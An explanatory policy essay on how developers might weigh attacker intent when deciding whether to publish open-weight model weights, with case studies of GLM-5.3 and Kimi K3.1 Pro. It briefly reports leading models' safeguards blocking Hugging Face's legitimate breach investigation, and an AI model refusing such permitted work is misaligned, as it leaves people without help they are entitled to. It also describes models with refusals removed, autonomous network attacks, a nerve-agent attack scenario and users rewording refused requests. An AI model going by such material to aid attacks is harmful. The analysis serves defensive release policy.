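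Export controls can do little about the weights themselves. An American rule announced in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted published ones, and the government dropped it that May. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious one, because the largest open models need a lot of them. Just Security, a law and policy site, concedes that controls on chipmaking equipment impose costs and delays, but doubts that they can decide who leads in AI. Hardware controls would probably hinder a hostile government that wants to run thousands of copies of a model more than a small group that can rent a few chips, and they would hardly affect someone whose model fits on a laptop.

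Controls on materials are more promising for biological and chemical attacks. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop a customer from buying part of a dangerous virus. The European Union already restricts sales to the public of several chemicals used in homemade bombs. These checks happen when someone tries to buy the material, perhaps years after downloading the model, so a supplier can respond to the customer's apparent intent at that time. They do not protect against attacks that need only software.

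## How can a release assessment use intent without depending on it?

A developer can't know what strangers will want to do with its model, but it can check whether different guesses would change its release decision. If every plausible guess leads to the same decision, the developer can consider intent without having to guess correctly.

### Four procedures

| Procedure | Information it needs | How it fails |
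|---|---|---|
| A capability limit alone | Tests of the model with its safeguards removed | It treats rare and common attackers alike, and misses cheap, frequent crimes below the limit |
| A capability limit, then scenarios that name a motive | The same tests, plus histories of real attackers | It covers only the motives somebody thought of |
| A range of intent assumptions | Measured uplift, plus the lowest and highest plausible number of attempts | A wide range blocks almost everything, and a narrow one hides a guess |
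| Expert estimates built from scenarios | Detailed stories, and people used to pricing rare losses | Experts can share a blind spot, and events may not correct them for decades |

Tse and colleagues come closest to the first procedure. They sort models into three zones without rating attackers' motives. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full, provided that versions without safeguards would also be acceptably safe. A yellow-zone model calls for staged or restricted access, and a red-zone model stays unpublished.

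A capability limit is fairly easy to enforce because another laboratory can repeat the tests. But a model that passes may still be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Scenarios that name a motive can suggest tests that the limit left out. A scenario about a ransom gang raises the question of what each break-in would cost, and one about a lone attacker raises the question of whether the model could replace an accomplice. The developer should use these scenarios to add tests or safeguards, but never to justify releasing a model that failed the limit. It should also be careful with vivid scenarios, because each added detail makes a scenario more convincing even though it makes it less probable.

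To apply the third procedure, suppose a model's benefits are worth 20 lives a year, and the model adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that an attempt to kill 10,000 people succeeds. Each attempt then adds one expected death, so the release does more good than harm if there are fewer than 20 attempts a year. A developer that considers anything from 0.1 to 10 attempts a year plausible can publish the model. If the model instead adds 0.2 percentage points, each attempt adds 20 expected deaths and the break-even point falls to one attempt a year, which is within the plausible range, so the developer should hold the model back.

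The developer has to choose the ends of the range, though it never has to say which number of attempts is correct. A company that wants to publish could set the top of the range at half an attempt a year and approve both models. The developer should therefore commit to a range before it sees the test results, and preferably let outsiders choose it.

Verbal ratings like those of Kempkey and colleagues are not enough for this purpose, because a developer who knows only that attempts will probably rise can't tell whether they will pass the break-even point.

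### "Dark Speculation", step by step

*Dark Speculation* describes a way to put numbers on attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues divide the work between an agency that writes stories and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers. The agency could be a government body, a charity or an insurance company.

1. The agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, setting out who does what and in what order. At least one step should be a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster.
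2. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency multiplies frequency by average loss for each kind of event, imagined or real, and adds up the results.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process until a further round would cost more than it is worth.

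One of their sample stories is about a terrorist who gets a nerve agent design from an AI model, makes the agent in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The terrorist's intent is a premise of the story. The underwriters have to judge how common such people are, but they report that judgment only as part of a single number, the frequency. A developer could adapt the method by asking for two frequencies, one with the model published and one without. It should also ask the underwriters to state separately how many people they expect to try.

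Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write attack stories from the underwriters who estimate their probabilities, so that a story doesn't get a higher estimate because it is frightening. They also calculate how much expected loss an analyst misses by not writing stories. Suppose underwriters expect a certain attack once in 500 years, at a cost of $50 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of that attack would count $30 million on average and miss $70 million. This assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they all underrate the same kind of attacker, more rounds of estimates won't correct the error.

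The paper has a mathematical model and sample stories but no trial of the full process. In the nearest precedent for that process, the US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers in 2024 to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The insurers did not have to estimate the chance that anyone would attempt the attack, which is the part that depends on intent.

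Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their model treats attacks as independent, but several may follow the discovery of one new method. Writers may imagine only disasters that resemble past ones, and attackers could learn from the published stories. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against banning a technology just because somebody can write a horrific story about it.

### An illustrative assessment sheet

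The sheet below is an example for a hypothetical open-weight model. With its refusals removed, the model can break into small, badly protected company networks and coach a novice through much of a biology project. No existing open-weight model is as good at the biology. The intent column covers each actor's goal and willingness to kill large numbers of people.

| Actor | Present capability | Likely uplift | Intent | Restraints | Evidence that would change the rating |
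|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilistic cell of four | Low: guns and simple bombs | High for biological planning, low for getting materials | Destruction; very high willingness | Almost none, though a member might inform | Lower: novices fail a full practical test. Higher: police find a similar cell with laboratory equipment |
| Ransomware group | Moderate: rents tools and buys passwords | More attacks, but not much harder ones | Money; very low willingness | Fear of police, and a need for victims who can pay | Lower: break-ins cost as much as with existing models. Higher: gangs stop avoiding hospitals |
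| Weak state programme | Moderate: has staff and buildings but few experts | Moderate to high for expertise, low for equipment | Survival of the government; low willingness | Fear of retaliation | Lower: experts gain little from the model. Higher: the government expects to be overthrown |
| Strong state programme | Very high: has specialists and its own test records | Low | Power over rivals; very low in peacetime | Fear of retaliation, and of disease spreading home | Lower: inspectors confirm that the programme has closed. Higher: a major war begins |

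An assessor can cover the intent and restraints columns to see whether the decision depends on intent. The cell and the weak state would still gain a lot of biological skill, so the developer should keep the weights private for now. Uncovering the columns would not change the decision, because the cell is extremely willing to kill.

If later tests show that neither novices nor experts get much biological help, the ransomware group becomes the main concern, and the answer may depend on what is already available. British and American government agencies tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they found it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial access. If the hypothetical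 model is no better at this than Kimi K3 and no cheaper to run, then regardless of the gang's intent, it gains almost nothing from the model.

If the model makes break-ins much cheaper, the intent column does affect the decision. An assessor who assumed that every gang wanted mass death would block the release, while one who assumed that gangs want money would weigh the harm from extra crime, including accidental deaths, against the benefits to defenders. The second assumption fits the record of such gangs much better, but the developer should say openly that its decision depends on that assumption.

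### What a host can learn about intent

A company that hosts its model can replace some of these guesses with evidence. An identity check connects an account to a person or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to return. It also helps the company judge requests, since a request to exploit a software flaw is routine from a security company but more worrying from someone using a stolen credit card. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting such flaws.

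A user's conduct can be better evidence of intent than their identity. A student might ask how a toxin works, but someone who then asks how to buy the ingredients unnoticed, and rewords each question the model refuses, gives the company much stronger evidence of harmful intent.

Even strong signs of intent can leave a lot of doubt, because attackers are rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 intends a serious attack, and a suspicious pattern of requests is 1,000 times as common among those users as among others. A user who shows the pattern has only about a 1% chance of being an attacker. If the user also gave a false identity, which attackers do 20 times as often as others, the chance rises to about 17%, assuming the two signs are independent. That is enough reason to restrict the account and ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the user is planning an attack.

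A developer could host a model first and use what it learns about users to set the range of intent it assumes for a later open release. If it finds no would-be attackers among a million users, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 3 in a million, or 6 in a million if the developer would notice only half of all attackers. If ten million people later downloaded the weights, they could include 60 attackers, and perhaps more, because careful attackers avoid services that keep records.

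Developers cannot enforce identity checks, content filters or oversight of how customers use a model once its weights are public, so Tse and colleagues had to adapt a framework for hosted models that relies on these safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, two Chinese developers tried to limit misuse of open models without rating the intent of the people who would download them. Z.AI controlled who could use GLM-5.3 first, and Moonshot reduced what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do.

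Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In August Z.AI said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia AI later co-wrote its framework for open models with Z.AI, so it isn't entirely independent.

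The two-week delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.AI also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is short, given that many organisations had still not installed the fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months after Microsoft released it. After the delay, Z.AI published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would not be able to control how people used or modified them.

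Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve the model's general programming skill. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of hacking capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). China's government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before, so Moonshot may also have had legal reasons.

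| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Kimi K3's score comes from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The unfiltered new model scored 57.5 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The model Moonshot released was therefore still much better at hacking than Kimi K3, scoring 48 points higher.

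The filtering may also be easier to undo than it sounds. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in later training. Leaving material out of that later training couldn't remove what the base had already learned. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering might work better for biology, where a developer can remove specialist virology without making the model much worse at most other tasks.

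Moonshot's approach requires no knowledge of users because it gives everyone the same weaker model. But defenders also get a weaker tool for testing their own networks.

### Objections to using intent

A release decision needs only a rough estimate of the number of attackers, and court records and histories of past attacks provide some evidence for one. This weakens the first objection, that developers lack secret intelligence such as intercepted messages or defectors' accounts of weapons programmes. Secret intelligence often misses small groups anyway. The objection is stronger for states, whose programmes leave fewer public traces. A developer could ask several governments to check its assumptions about states, and should use a wider range of estimates where those governments disagree or won't answer.

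Ratings may also be political. An American company and a Chinese one would probably have different countries in mind when filling in the strong state's row, and each might find its own government's restraint more convincing. Ratings can also be unfair to religious or ethnic groups if assessors treat membership as evidence of violent intent. Assessors can reduce both problems by describing hypothetical actors and their conduct on the sheet, without naming a country or a faith. Zhang's capability profiles already do this. Assessors could also ask reviewers from rival countries to fill in the sheet separately and publish where they differ.

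Unfairness is arguably a bigger problem for hosted models, because a host that misjudges a customer can deny them a useful tool, while anyone can use a published model regardless of how an assessor rates them. Axios reported that the AI company Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach after the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Hosts should therefore let customers appeal, and should rely more on what people do than on where they come from.

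The most serious objection to using intent is that a low score can excuse a release. A company under commercial pressure could assume that terrorists aren't interested in biology and publish a model that a capability limit would have blocked. One reply is to let intent make the decision stricter but never more lenient. This works well for models that might help someone kill thousands of people, because a mistaken low score would do so much harm. For ordinary crime, the same rule would keep many useful models private because of attackers who probably don't exist. Developers could let low scores count in favour of release for these lesser harms if outsiders had set the range of intent beforehand.

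### The marginal-risk case for openness

Some defenders of open models think most of this work is unnecessary. If a new model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, publishing it adds very little risk, however many people want to do harm. The developer can then compare the model with existing tools instead of assessing intent. It should also count the benefits, such as the flaws that GLM models found and the help that Hugging Face received.

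Tse and colleagues accept much of this argument. They would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and use lighter measures for models well below that level. They also note that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

The comparison can mislead when the existing tool is a hosted model. Suppose an open model and a hosted one get the same score on a hacking test, but the host would close half of attackers' accounts before they finished. The open model would add risk despite the equal scores. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models with leading hacking skills. He has a commercial interest, since OpenAI mostly sells hosted access, but hosts do have controls that Z.AI gave up when it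 published the weights.

The result also depends on which model the developer chooses for comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much riskier when compared with Kimi K3 than when compared with its own unfiltered version. The fairest comparison would be with the best open model available on the day of release, which may have been GLM-5.3. Moonshot's score came from its own internal test, so it can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym. Someone would have to run both models on the same test, with their safeguards removed, to find out how much Moonshot's release added.
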